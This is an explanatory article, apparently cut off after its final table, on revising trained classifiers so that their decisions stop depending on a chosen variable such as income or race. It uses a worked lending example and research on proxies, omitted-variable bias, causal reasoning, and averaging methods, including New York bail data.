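# How to revise a trained classifier so that its decisions no longer depend on a chosen variable

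## What it means for a decision to depend on a variable

A classifier is a trained model that turns facts about a case into a score and, through a threshold, into a decision. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, courts to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, and colleges to identify students who may drop out. An organisation may want to stop one variable from influencing a classifier's decisions, even if the classifier predicts well. This chosen variable may be a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race or sex that the law or a policy forbids as a basis for decisions, or it may be something ordinary, such as income.

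A variable can influence a decision in several ways, and a change that ends one of them may leave the others in place. The obvious remedy of deleting the variable's column from the data is therefore often a poor one.

### From facts to a decision

Training starts from past cases whose outcomes the organisation already knows. A lender has records of earlier borrowers: what they earned, how they handled other debts, whether they repaid. A learning algorithm searches a family of mathematical functions for one whose outputs come close to those outcomes, and the lender then applies that function to new applicants. In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2022), Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the ideal that training aims at. For an applicant with inputs x, the best score is the probability of a good outcome among all people with those same inputs:

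r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for a repaid loan. The decision comes from comparing r(x) with a threshold that depends on what mistakes cost. In their credit example, Barocas and colleagues assume that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. Lending is then profitable only when the chance of repayment exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86.

An invented lender makes the rest easier to follow. Its applicants fall into two groups of equal size, A and B. In group A 60% have a high income, and in group B 30% do. Among high earners 20% have missed a payment on some earlier debt, and among low earners 50% have, whatever their group. The classifier reads two facts, income and missed payments, and computes

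score = 0.50 + 0.30 (if income is high) − 0.20 (if the applicant has missed a payment)

The lender approves every applicant who scores at least 0.45. Only four scores are possible:

| Income | Missed payment | Score | Decision | Per 100 in A | Per 100 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | 0.80 | Approve | 48 | 24 |
| High | Yes | 0.60 | Approve | 12 | 6 |
| Low | No | 0.50 | Approve | 20 | 35 |
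| Low | Yes | 0.30 | Refuse | 20 | 35 |

The lender refuses only low earners with a missed payment. They make up 20% of group A (half of the 40% with low incomes) and 35% of group B (half of the 70% with low incomes), so the lender approves 80% of A and 65% of B. The average score is 0.616 in A and 0.508 in B.

Treat the score as each applicant's true chance of repaying. This rules out one easy explanation of the gap between the groups, that the model is simply wrong about group B. It also means that no revision can make the predictions better, so whatever the lender gains by revising the classifier, it will not be accuracy. (The threshold is kinder than most real ones. It would suit a lender that earns about a fifth more on a good loan than it loses on a bad one. The figures are there to keep the arithmetic short.)

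### Why revise a classifier instead of retraining it

The lender could use its records to train a new model with the new requirement built in. Barocas and colleagues point out that this can give the most useful classifier, because the algorithm takes the requirement into account during training. The alternative is post-processing, which organisations choose mainly out of necessity. It changes a trained model's outputs or parts without retraining it from the start.

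Many organizations that use a classifier do not own it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that third parties supplied a third of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. Vendors rarely give customers access to the model itself. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, examined the systems that colleges buy to flag students at risk of dropping out, and report that the contracts generally forbid a college to see or modify the model. Customers are left mostly with the model's scores. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, adds that a vendor retrains on its own schedule, or offers only an interface that returns predictions without revealing how the model works.

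The Federal Reserve's nonbinding *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026, covers cases where a bank never receives a vendor's code, data or method. The agencies still expect the bank to check how the model performs, and they mention that such checks can support an adjustment to the model's output. Under the guidance, validation generally comes before a model's first use, so even a bank that owns its model might hesitate to replace it. An adjustment also needs justifying, but the bank can compare it against a model whose record it knows.

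For the largest models, retraining a whole network just to shift the balance between accuracy and fairness is economically infeasible, according to *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026). Public bodies face a similar problem with much simpler tools. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) observe that for-profit companies own many widely used risk scores, and that developing replacements would be expensive and perhaps politically impractical. When it runs, their own method needs only the old prediction and the person's value of the sensitive attribute.

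None of this is evidence that post-processing works. In theory, little may be lost if the original score is already close to the true probability. Barocas and colleagues cite a proof that, when the aim is equal error rates across groups, adjusting an ideal score gives the best classifier that meets the aim. But in practice, McConvey and colleagues tried six output adjustments on data from 168,550 student records at one Ontario college, under simulated contract restrictions, and found that the adjustments shifted disparities without consistently reducing them.

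### Three ways to depend on a variable

**The model takes the variable as an input.** The lender's formula includes income, and changing an applicant's income from low to high while holding everything else fixed raises the score by 0.30. Anyone who can submit cases to the model can run this check, even without seeing inside it.

Income can change an applicant's score without changing the decision. An applicant with no missed payment moves from 0.50 to 0.80, and the lender approves either way. An applicant with a missed payment moves from 0.30 to 0.60, which turns a refusal into an approval. So the formula uses everyone's income, but in this narrow sense the decision depends on income only for people who have missed a payment. Group is not an input to the formula. Datta and colleagues (2017) explain in *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* that a test for explicit use of an attribute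 requires that attribute to be one of the model's inputs. The lender therefore passes such a test for group automatically, even though the 15-point gap in approvals remains.

**The model uses proxies for the variable.** A proxy is an input that carries information about the chosen variable and can stand in for it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples from lending. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) mentions names and the languages people speak at home. Barocas and colleagues show how weak proxies can combine. Visiting Pinterest used to be slightly correlated with being female in the United States. The correlation was too weak to identify anyone's gender, but a full browsing history contains many such hints, which together can identify it fairly well.

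In the loan example, income is a proxy for group. Of every 200 applicants, 110 have low incomes and 70 of those belong to B, so knowing that an applicant has a low income raises the chance that they belong to B from 50% to about 64%. A missed payment is likewise a proxy for income, because it raises the chance that the applicant has a low income from 55% to about 75%.

To judge whether such a link is strong enough to matter, Sharma measures how much a value of the input multiplies the odds of belonging to a group. For low income and group B, that factor is 0.70/0.40, or 1.75. Flagging any input that makes membership, say, 95% likely would treat groups unequally. It would require a factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so proxies for small minorities would nearly always go unflagged. Sharma also looks at the single most revealing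 value of an input rather than its overall correlation with the group. If a yes-or-no input is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it, the correlation is weak, but each "yes" identifies a member of the group with certainty.

A model's inputs can carry information about a variable without the model using that information in its decisions. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes a proxy's association with an attribute from its causal effect on the model's output, and Datta and colleagues require both for proxy use. This distinction helps in interpreting experiments. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, removed the gender column from the records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan and trained a second model to predict gender from the remaining data. It reached an AUC of up to 0.65,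 meaning that it correctly ranked a random pair of one man and one woman up to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best when the inputs included age and marital status, but credit limits and bill amounts also carried information about gender.

An AUC of 0.65 for guessing gender is a modest leak. It establishes that the information was available, so Navya and colleagues seem to go too far in presenting it as proof of hidden discrimination. The models that predicted default showed almost no gap between men and women on the standard measures. They may still have used gender information in ways that cancelled out on average, and the analysis also showed that inputs such as age weighed differently for the two sexes. But success at guessing gender is not enough to determine whether the models used that information to predict default.

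The reason a proxy helps predict the outcome also matters. Weerts and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, discuss a legal definition that reserves the term "proxy discrimination" for inputs whose predictive power comes from their link with the protected characteristic. With income as the chosen variable, a missed payment would not fit that definition, because among people with the same income, those who have missed a payment are 20 points less likely to repay. A missed payment also carries information about income, so keeping it as an input can leave decisions dependent on income, but removing it would discard information about repayment that income doesn't provide.

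**The variable shapes other inputs.** People with low incomes have less slack in their budgets and miss more payments, so their income affects the payment record that the classifier uses. In the example, a low income raises the chance of a missed payment by 30 percentage points, and a missed payment lowers the score by 0.20, so this route lowers a low earner's score by 0.06 on average. The formula also subtracts 0.30 directly for low income, which brings the total difference to 0.36. Low earners score 0.40 on average and high earners 0.76.

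Not every proxy for a variable is an effect of it. Suppose the lender also recorded years of schooling. Schooling would be a proxy for income, because educated people tend to earn more, but a pay rise does not add to the years someone spent at school. If an applicant's income were different, the payment record might change, but the schooling would not.

### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

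Questions of this sort call for a causal model, a set of equations that says which variables bring about which others. Drawn as a graph, the loan example looks like this:

```
group --> income -----------------------> score --> decision
            |                               ^
            +-----> missed payment ---------+
```

Each arrow stands for a direct effect of one variable on the next. In *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023) define X as having a causal effect on Y if intervening to set X to one value instead of another changes the distribution of Y.

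A mediator is a variable in the middle of a route, as missed payments are between income and the score. The direct effect of income on the score is the 0.30 in the formula, which passes through no mediator, and the indirect effect is the 0.06 that passes through missed payments. Group affects the score only through income, and from there along both routes.

Omitting an arrow from the graph is also a claim. There is no arrow from group to missed payment because high earners miss payments equally often in A and B. The arrow from group to income is more debatable, since a third factor, such as the region a family comes from, may help determine both. Such a common cause, called a confounder, makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other. Researchers often start from the standard fairness model, a template that allows for confounders. In *FairCauseSyn* (2025), this model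 has four parts (protected attribute, confounders, mediators and outcome) and splits the link between attribute and outcome into a direct effect, an indirect effect through the mediators, and a spurious remainder that comes from the confounders.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the consequences follow. Causal theorists write it do(X = x), and on the graph it deletes every arrow into X but keeps the arrows out of X. Setting a variable can give a different result from observing it. If careful people both earn more and pay on time, high earners will have cleaner records than low earners, and a lender that compares the two groups will overestimate how much a pay rise would improve anyone's record. The running example assumes no such hidden factor. Giving everybody a high income lowers the share with missed payments to 20% in both groups. The lender then approves everyone,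 since even a high earner with a missed payment scores 0.60.

Interventions describe populations, whereas a counterfactual asks what would have happened to one person, or on one occasion, had something been different, given what did happen. Barocas and colleagues illustrate the difference with a driver who picks one of two routes at random each morning. On half of all days, traffic is bad everywhere. On the other days, each route independently has a 1/2 chance of being blocked by an accident and is otherwise clear. If the driver is sent down the first route on an arbitrary morning, the chance of clear traffic is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. But if the driver took the second route and got stuck, the probability that traffic was bad everywhere that day rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the chance that the first route would have been clear is only 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

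The background factors in this example are general traffic conditions and accidents, the unobserved causes that stay the same when the driver imagines choosing differently. Loan applicants have background factors too. A low earner may have missed a payment because she ran out of money, in which case a higher income would have prevented it. Or she may have been in hospital and forgotten, in which case a higher income would have made no difference. Her counterfactual score is the score she would have received if her income had been high and everything affected by income had changed accordingly. It is 0.80 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. Counterfactual fairness is a formal requirement that compares the actual decision about a person with the decision in such an altered world.

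Causal methods are most open to challenge when they make counterfactual claims about individuals. The lender knows that 20% of high earners and 50% of low earners miss payments, but those rates are consistent with many different accounts of which individuals would have paid on time if they had earned more. Barocas and colleagues warn that two models can share the same graph and agree about the result of every intervention, yet give different answers about counterfactuals. More data of the same kind won't show which model is right, so someone has to make an assumption about the background factors and defend it.

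Mishler and colleagues note a controversy over whether it means anything to ask what would have happened to a person if their race or gender had been different. They also doubt that the answer would always be useful. A child welfare worker, for example, has to judge the danger a child is in now, and should not base the decision on the danger the child would have faced if they had lived their whole life as a member of another race. A change in income is easier to imagine, because people get raises and lose jobs, and a lender can look at what happened to their payments afterwards.

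## Deleting the variable or holding it fixed

The lender has three simple ways to stop its classifier from using income directly. If it has the training records, it can drop the income column and fit a new model. If it has access to the existing model's workings, it can cut out the part that processes income. Entering the same income for everybody only requires the ability to submit cases to the existing model. The effect of these changes on how the classifier uses missed payments, the remaining input, is less obvious.

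### Dropping the input and refitting

Without income, the best score the lender can give is the average chance of repayment among everyone with the same payment record. Take 100 applicants, half from each group. On average 63.5 of them have a clean record: 36 high earners with a 0.80 chance of repaying and 27.5 low earners with a 0.50 chance, which averages to 0.670. The other 36.5 have missed a payment: 9 high earners at 0.60 and 27.5 low earners at 0.30, for an average of 0.374. The refitted classifier is therefore

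score = 0.670 − 0.296 (if the applicant has missed a payment)

The old penalty for a missed payment was 0.20. The penalty grew because a missed payment is now the model's only sign of low income, not because missed payments have become more dangerous.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and for linear regression an exact formula describes it. Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), in *Impartial Predictive Modeling*, use it to explain why deleting race or sex can fail. In words:

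weight after refitting = weight in the full model + (slope linking the two inputs × weight of the dropped variable)

The slope comes from a separate regression that predicts the dropped variable from the remaining inputs. In the example, 56.7% of applicants with a clean record have a high income, against 24.7% of those with a missed payment, so the slope is −0.320. The formula gives the payment record a new weight of −0.20 + (−0.320 × 0.30) = −0.296, because part of income's old weight has moved to it.

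At the threshold of 0.45, the new model approves everyone with a clean record and nobody else, which is 68% of group A and 59% of group B. The gap between the groups narrows from 15 points to 9, but only because the lender now refuses high earners with a missed payment, who make up 12% of applicants from A and 6% from B. No low earner gains a loan. Scores also still differ by income, averaging 0.611 for high earners and 0.522 for low earners. This gap of 0.089 comes entirely from missed payments, which accounted for a gap of only 0.06 in the original model.

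Johnson and colleagues give a similar example with 1,000 borrowers, two education levels and two groups. When the model includes group, high education lowers the predicted chance of default by 0.30. When they drop group and refit the model, the reduction grows to 0.35. The change mostly affects one group, which makes up three quarters of the borrowers with low education.

Besides shifting weight between existing inputs, more flexible models can combine them into a stand-in for the deleted variable. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), by Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, describes a decision tree (a model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions) trained on about 48,000 census records to predict who has a high income. The researchers left out marital status, but the tree relied on a "relationship" column, which was essentially a more detailed version of it. After they removed that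 column too and retrained the tree, its predictions had little association with marital status overall. However, one part of the tree, a rule combining age, sex and capital losses, still tracked marital status fairly closely. None of those columns is an obvious stand-in for marriage, and removing all of them could have hurt the model's performance.

Some developers try to clean the remaining inputs instead of deleting them. One common tool subtracts from each input whatever a linear formula can predict from the sensitive attribute. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested this with large pretrained models that use labelled rows of a table as examples to predict new rows. After the cleaning, such a model could recover the sensitive attribute with 100% accuracy, probably because the subtraction shifts each group's values differently and so leaves a trace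 of the attribute. Cleaning only the example rows made the attribute much harder to recover and the predictions fairer.

### Feeding the old model a constant

The lender can avoid the larger penalty by leaving the model alone and entering the same income for every applicant. A missed payment then still costs 0.20, and the gap in average score between high and low earners falls to 0.06. The decisions depend on which income the lender enters:

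| Classifier | Score, clean record | Score, missed payment | Approved in A | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 or 0.50 | 0.60 or 0.30 | 80% | 65% |
| Refitted without income | 0.670 | 0.374 | 68% | 59% |
| Income fixed at "high" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| Income fixed at "low" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 68% | 59% |

The right constant cannot be determined from the data. In this formula, switching from "low" to "high" adds 0.30 to every score, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold by 0.30. The constant therefore affects how many loans the lender makes, and the lender should treat the choice as a policy decision. Under "high" it lends to the 27.5% of applicants whose true chance of repaying is only 0.30, while under "low" it turns away the 9% who have missed a payment but would repay with probability 0.60. Neither constant leaves the scores usable as probabilities, because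 they average 0.727 under "high" and 0.427 under "low", while 56.2% of applicants would repay.

Deleting the income term from the formula involves the same choice of a constant, though a team may make it without noticing. The lender's formula starts at 0.50 and adds 0.30 for a high income. Starting at 0.80 and subtracting 0.30 for a low income would give the same scores. But deleting the income term from the first version scores everyone as a low earner, while deleting it from the second scores everyone as a high earner.

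The constant matters even more in models that don't simply add up their inputs. If a decision tree splits on income first, fixing income at "high" sends everyone down the branch fitted to high earners, which may treat missed payments quite differently from the other branch. The constant can also create odd cases, such as an unemployed applicant with a high salary. The training data will contain few such applicants, so the model's score for them deserves little trust.

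Johnson and colleagues recommend a version of this repair in which the model is fitted with the sensitive variable included, but the variable is left out when making predictions. They first centre the variable, so that leaving it out amounts to fixing it at its average and the average prediction stays the same. This is close to averaging the variable out, which the next section covers. In their loan example, the education difference stays at 0.30, and the gap between the groups' average predicted default falls from 0.25 to 0.15, compared with 0.17 when they drop the variable and refit. Accuracy falls very little, with their error measure rising from 13.84 to 13.93, compared with 13.91 for refitting.

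Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, likewise advise training on all relevant variables, including sensitive ones, because excluding them may make outcomes less equal between subgroups. Their argument is theoretical, so it gives little idea of how large the benefit would be for a real bank.

Holding a variable fixed works as intended only if the model gave it the right weight. *Orthogonalizing Inputs* (Gillis, 2024) tested the approach on US mortgage data and German credit data using the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weights and drops inputs that add little to the prediction. The lasso dropped race or sex from some models and kept them with varying weights in others. Once every applicant had the same value for race or sex, those differences led to meaningfully different decisions and different gaps between groups.

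In the lender's example, suppose the lasso had shrunk the weight on income from 0.30 to 0.10 and left the weight on the payment record free to adjust. By the omitted-variable formula, the penalty for a missed payment would have risen to about 0.264. Fixing income at a constant would then remove the 0.10, but the rest of income's influence would already have moved into the payment record. If the lasso had dropped income altogether, the model would have no income input to hold constant.

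### What happens when there are many inputs

An earlier simulation tested deletion when a lender knows a great deal about each applicant, using mortgage applications from the Boston area in 1990. The records contain no defaults, so the researchers simulated them, assuming that race had no direct effect on default. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants with about fifty variables each, then scored 2,000 new applicants. When the forest included race, its predicted default rates differed between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Much of the difference remained after they removed race. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

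The result for race alone is not very surprising, because race had no direct effect on the simulated defaults. A well-fitted model therefore made little use of it, and deleting it removed little. The gap came from other characteristics that differed between the groups. The second deletion is more informative because it shows how much the remaining forty or so variables could still convey. Because the defaults were simulated, these results don't show how large the gaps are in actual lending.

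The researchers also ran the lasso on ten samples from the same population. It selected noticeably different variables each time, but its predictions for each group looked similar across samples. So a lender that checks the selected variables for race or its proxies could reach a different conclusion with each sample, even when the lending decisions are about the same.

Deleting a variable can even widen a gap if that variable was correcting for a fault in another one. Suppose a credit score counts loans repaid to finance companies less than loans repaid to banks, and minority borrowers use finance companies more. A model trained with race as an input can give the score less weight for minority borrowers, but a model without race cannot make that correction directly. The argument is sound for badly measured inputs, but the forest comparison doesn't demonstrate it, since the gap there either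 persisted or shrank.

### Cutting out the part that stands in for the variable

If deleting whole columns is too crude, the lender might look inside the model for the specific calculation that stands in for the variable. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, developed an algorithm for this. It treats the model as a program and goes through its sub-expressions, such as a single question in a decision tree or a sum of terms in a formula. It flags any sub-expression P that meets the researchers' two conditions for proxy use, association with the protected attribute Z and influence on the output. The measure of association is

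association(P, Z) = 1 − [H(P | Z) + H(Z | P)] / H(P, Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so H(P | Z) is the uncertainty that remains about P once Z is known. The result is 0 if P and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when one person's value of P is replaced with that of another person drawn at random.

Examining a model's internals can reveal proxies that don't show up in its decisions. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that wants to avoid lending in Black neighbourhoods without showing a racial gap in approvals. In those ZIP codes, it refuses applicants who are eager to borrow and approves those with little interest, who will probably turn the loan down. In white ZIP codes it does the opposite. Approvals are then not associated with race, but the model still bases its decisions partly on ZIP code,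 which is associated with race.

In the lender's formula, income has an association of about 0.035 with group. A small number on this scale can represent a large difference: here, 60% of A and 30% of B have high incomes. Income's influence is about 0.17, because swapping it changes the decision only for some of the applicants with a missed payment. The payment record has more influence, about 0.28, but its association with group is only 0.003. With thresholds of 0.02 for association and 0.10 for influence, the algorithm would flag income but not the payment record.

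A person then has to judge whether the flagged use is acceptable, since a business may have good reason to use income. If it isn't, the algorithm tries replacing the flagged expression, or a smaller expression in or near it, with the constant that best preserves the model's usefulness. Among the replacements that bring association or influence below its threshold, it keeps the one that reduces usefulness least, then searches again. Each repair makes the model smaller, so the process must end, and when it does, no unacceptable use above the thresholds remains.

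If usefulness means agreement with the old decisions, the algorithm would set the lender's income input to "low", which changes 9% of decisions, rather than "high", which changes 27.5%. Choosing the constant is still a policy decision, but the algorithm makes it automatically, and here it selects the value that leads the lender to refuse more people.

Datta and colleagues demonstrated the repair on the same census records, treating a prediction of income above $50,000 as a loan approval and gender as the protected attribute. They removed gender before training, but the resulting tree began with a question about relationship status, whose possible answers included "husband" and "wife". The algorithm kept this question and replaced a later one, about education, with a constant. That greatly reduced the influence of the relationship question and left most of the tree unchanged. The researchers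 acknowledge that removing the gender information from the relationship column would have been a better fix.

Their other two cases involved detection only. In data on 118 New Haven firefighters from the US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the promotion rule as a whole had an association of 0.044 with race, but its separate branches for lieutenants and captains had higher associations, 0.051 and 0.060. In 125 Japanese credit applications, a tree trained without gender had an association of only 0.005 with gender. Its first question, about joblessness, had a higher association of 0.020, though a lender could well defend asking it.

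The companion paper on privacy, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, reports a harder test of detection and repair. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues trained one decision tree to predict students' grades and another to predict their alcohol use, then inserted the second into the first at random positions. The algorithm found the inserted proxy every time. After repair, the model's agreement with its unrepaired version fell in proportion to the proxy's influence. But a complete proxy planted in one place is fairly easy to find. The paper acknowledges that the algorithm can miss a large number of weak proxies that matter only in combination. A lender's model with fifty correlated inputs is likely to contain such proxies.

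The method also needs full access to the model and data on the protected attribute, so most customers of outside vendors cannot use it. It assumes that nobody designed the model to evade it. The number of sub-expressions to check grows exponentially with the size of a logistic regression, and deep neural networks are too large for the method, so they require the erasure techniques covered later.

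Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, say the earlier approach takes too much computation for real-world models and offer a faster search for linear regression. Their search can combine any fraction of each term in the formula. In one of their illustrations, one term is too weakly associated with the protected attribute to count as a proxy and another has too little influence, but 70% of the first plus all of the second crosses both thresholds. The search can therefore find proxies spread over several inputs, at least in linear models, but removing them is a separate step.

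### When deletion is enough

Deleting a variable is always enough if the only requirement is that the model not use it as an input. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls removing protected attributes an ineffective way to achieve fairness, because other inputs encode them redundantly. That is usually true of rich data, but deletion removes the whole dependence when the remaining inputs carry no information about the variable, singly or in combination. If high and low earners missed payments equally often, refitting without income would leave the penalty at 0.20, and both groups would have the same average score.

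A model's scores can differ with a variable even if the model gives that variable no weight. If the lender's formula had given income a weight of zero, deleting income would change nothing, and low earners would still score worse because they miss more payments. If the lender considers that difference legitimate, it only needs to end the direct use of income. Holding income constant does this better than refitting the model without it, because refitting increases the penalty for a missed payment.

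One practical check is the test that Navya and colleagues ran for gender, predicting the deleted variable from the inputs that remain. If even a flexible model does no better than guessing, deletion has probably done the job. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) proposes another check, which looks at how prediction errors are spread across groups. It refits the model without each variable in turn, measures the disparity again and tests whether the remainder is statistically significant. Sometimes the disparity shrinks, and sometimes it grows because the variable had been holding it down. (With few records, a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too weak to find the disparity.)

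The lender should decide which disparity it cares about before running such a check. Its original scores were correct on average for both groups. Refitting without income narrowed the gap in approvals but made the scores wrong for both groups. Applicants with a clean record now get 0.670 whichever group they belong to, although 71% of those from A and only 62% of those from B would repay.

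## Averaging the variable out of the score

A lender that holds income constant must choose a value for it, and in the example either 100% or 63.5% of applicants get a loan, depending on that choice. To avoid relying on a single value, the lender can instead score each applicant once for every possible income and average the scores, weighting each income by how common it is among all applicants.

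### The formula and its weights

The method starts from a classifier f(v, x) that takes the chosen variable v as an input alongside the other inputs x. The lender replaces each applicant's score with

g(x) = Σ_v f(v, x) P(v)

P(v) is the share of all applicants who have the value v. An applicant's own v appears nowhere in the result, so two applicants with the same x always get the same score.

The lender's formula already includes income, so no retraining is necessary. Since 45% of all applicants have a high income, the new scores are

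clean record: 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.635

missed payment: 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.435

At the threshold of 0.45, the lender approves everyone with a clean record, which is 68% of group A and 59% of group B. Refitting the model without income led to the same decisions, but the scores differ. A missed payment lowers the averaged score by 0.20, as in the original formula, but lowers the refitted model's score by 0.296. With a threshold of 0.40, the lender would approve everyone if it used the averaged scores, but would still refuse anyone with a missed payment if it used the refitted model.

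The two methods differ in how they weight the incomes. Suppose the lender weighted each income by P(v | x), its share among applicants with the same payment record. High earners make up 56.7% of applicants with a clean record and 24.7% of those with a missed payment, so the scores would be 0.670 and 0.374, the same as the refitted model's. The scores match because the best prediction without v always equals the average of f(v, x) with the weights P(v | x), as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*. A model trained without income therefore in effect estimates each applicant's income from the payment record, and using P(v) for everyone prevents this.

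The lender can use the same formula to average out the payment record and keep income. Since 36.5% of all applicants have missed a payment, high earners score 0.80 − 0.365 × 0.20 = 0.727 and low earners score 0.427. The lender then approves all high earners and no low earners, so it approves 60% of A and 30% of B.

| Applicant | Original | Refitted without income | Income averaged out | Payment record averaged out |
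|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record | 0.80 | 0.670 | 0.635 | 0.727 |
| High income, missed payment | 0.60 | 0.374 | 0.435 | 0.727 |
| Low income, clean record | 0.50 | 0.670 | 0.635 | 0.427 |
| Low income, missed payment | 0.30 | 0.374 | 0.435 | 0.427 |
| Approved in A | 80% | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| Approved in B | 65% | 59% | 59% | 30% |

Averaging out the payment record doubles the gap between the groups, from 15 points to 30. A clean record was the only way for a low earner to get a loan, and more of the people in that position belong to B. So the method reliably removes direct use of the targeted variable, but it can widen or narrow a gap between groups.

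Averaging out group itself would leave the 15-point gap unchanged, because the lender's formula has no group input. Even a new model trained with group as an input would give it no weight, because repayment in the example depends only on income and payment record.

The lender should average the scores before applying the threshold. If it averaged the decisions instead, an applicant with a missed payment would have a 45% chance of approval. When the formula is linear in v, averaging gives the same result as entering the mean value of v for everyone, which is what Johnson and colleagues do when they centre the variable. That shortcut fails for other models. A decision tree given an income of "0.45", for example, will send the applicant down one branch or the other. If income is an amount in dollars, the lender can score each applicant with many incomes drawn from its records and average the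 results. Data scientists already plot this average, in a "partial dependence plot", to see how a model responds to an input.

### When the average describes an intervention

Lindholm and colleagues also give a causal reading of the formula. Their graph has three variables: the one to be removed (V), the remaining inputs (X) and the outcome (Y). V may affect both X and Y, X may affect Y, and no hidden factor affects more than one of them. Intervening to set X = x deletes the arrow from V to X, so V keeps its ordinary distribution whatever x is. This gives

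E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_v E[Y | v, x] P(v)

The right-hand side equals the averaged score if f is the true expected outcome. The intervention acts on the inputs that stay in the model, so the score of 0.435 is the share of applicants who would repay if all of them, whatever their income, had a missed payment on file. The averaged score does not describe what would happen if someone's income changed.

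Because income affects the payment record, the loan example fits this graph when income is the variable to remove, but not when the payment record is. Giving everybody a high income would lower the share with missed payments to 20%, and 76% would then repay. The averaged score of 0.727 is lower because it keeps the share with missed payments at 36.5%, as if the lender raised everyone's income and then assigned payment records at random.

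The causal reading also fails when a hidden cause affects both the payment record and repayment. Suppose careful people both keep clean records and repay their loans. A clerical error that put a missed payment on a careful person's file wouldn't make that person less likely to repay, so the 0.20 penalty would overstate the effect of the missed payment itself. The result would still be the model's average score when someone sets the payment record, since the score depends only on the inputs, but the lender could no longer treat it as the effect of that change on repayment.

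Lindholm and colleagues therefore use causality to motivate the formula but do not require it. A lender that only wants to stop its model from inferring income can use the average without justifying a causal graph.

### Bail decisions in New York

Economists proposed the method before most of the machine learning literature on fairness existed. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, wanted to remove proxy effects without banning every input that correlates with race, sex or age. They tested their method on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which US states use to select unemployed people for help finding work. Their method predicted more accurately than leaving out the contentious inputs.

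Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, applied the approach to criminal courts. All eight of the criminal justice tools they surveyed exclude race. They argue that this exclusion creates proxy effects, and illustrate the argument with 100 invented defendants, half Black and half white. In this example, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. With race in the model, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk of missing a court date, and being Black adds 33.0. Without race in the model, a record adds 70.7 points.

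One of the two proposed remedies, the "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm, fits a linear model with race included and then enters the population's average value of race for every defendant. For a linear model, this is the same as the averaging formula. In the invented example, the resulting average predicted risk is 0.37 for white defendants and 0.64 for Black defendants. The averages are 0.32 and 0.67 when the model leaves race out, and 0.20 and 0.80 when it uses race fully.

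The "minorities-as-whites" algorithm fits the model on white defendants only and applies it to everyone. In the formula, this puts all the weight on one value of race, so it is closer to holding the variable fixed. Yang and Dobbie justify this choice by data quality. If police arrest Black people more readily, a criminal record may be a worse measure of past behaviour for Black defendants than for white defendants. They acknowledge that the choice of baseline group is normative and that one could equally build a "whites-as-minorities" version.

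The real data cover 264,379 cases that reached New York City courts between November 2008 and November 2013. All the defendants were Black or white men whom the courts released before trial, and 15% of them later missed a court date. The inputs resemble those of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool: age, type of charge, and earlier convictions and missed court dates, plus the average income of the county of arrest.

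Every input correlated with race, but leaving race out changed the weights only slightly:

| Input | Change in predicted risk, race included | Change in predicted risk, race left out |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years older | −2.6 points | −2.8 points |
| Drunk-driving charge | −6.4 points | −7.2 points |
| Each earlier missed court date | +2.4 points | +2.4 points |
| Black | +3.5 points | not in the model |

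Race had a weight of only 3.5 points here, a tenth of its weight in the invented example, so there was little to pass on to the other inputs.

Yang and Dobbie then simulated a policy of releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk:

| Model | Black share of those released | Share of those released who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race left out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
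| Colorblinding-inputs | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Minorities-as-whites | 70.3% | 8.42% |

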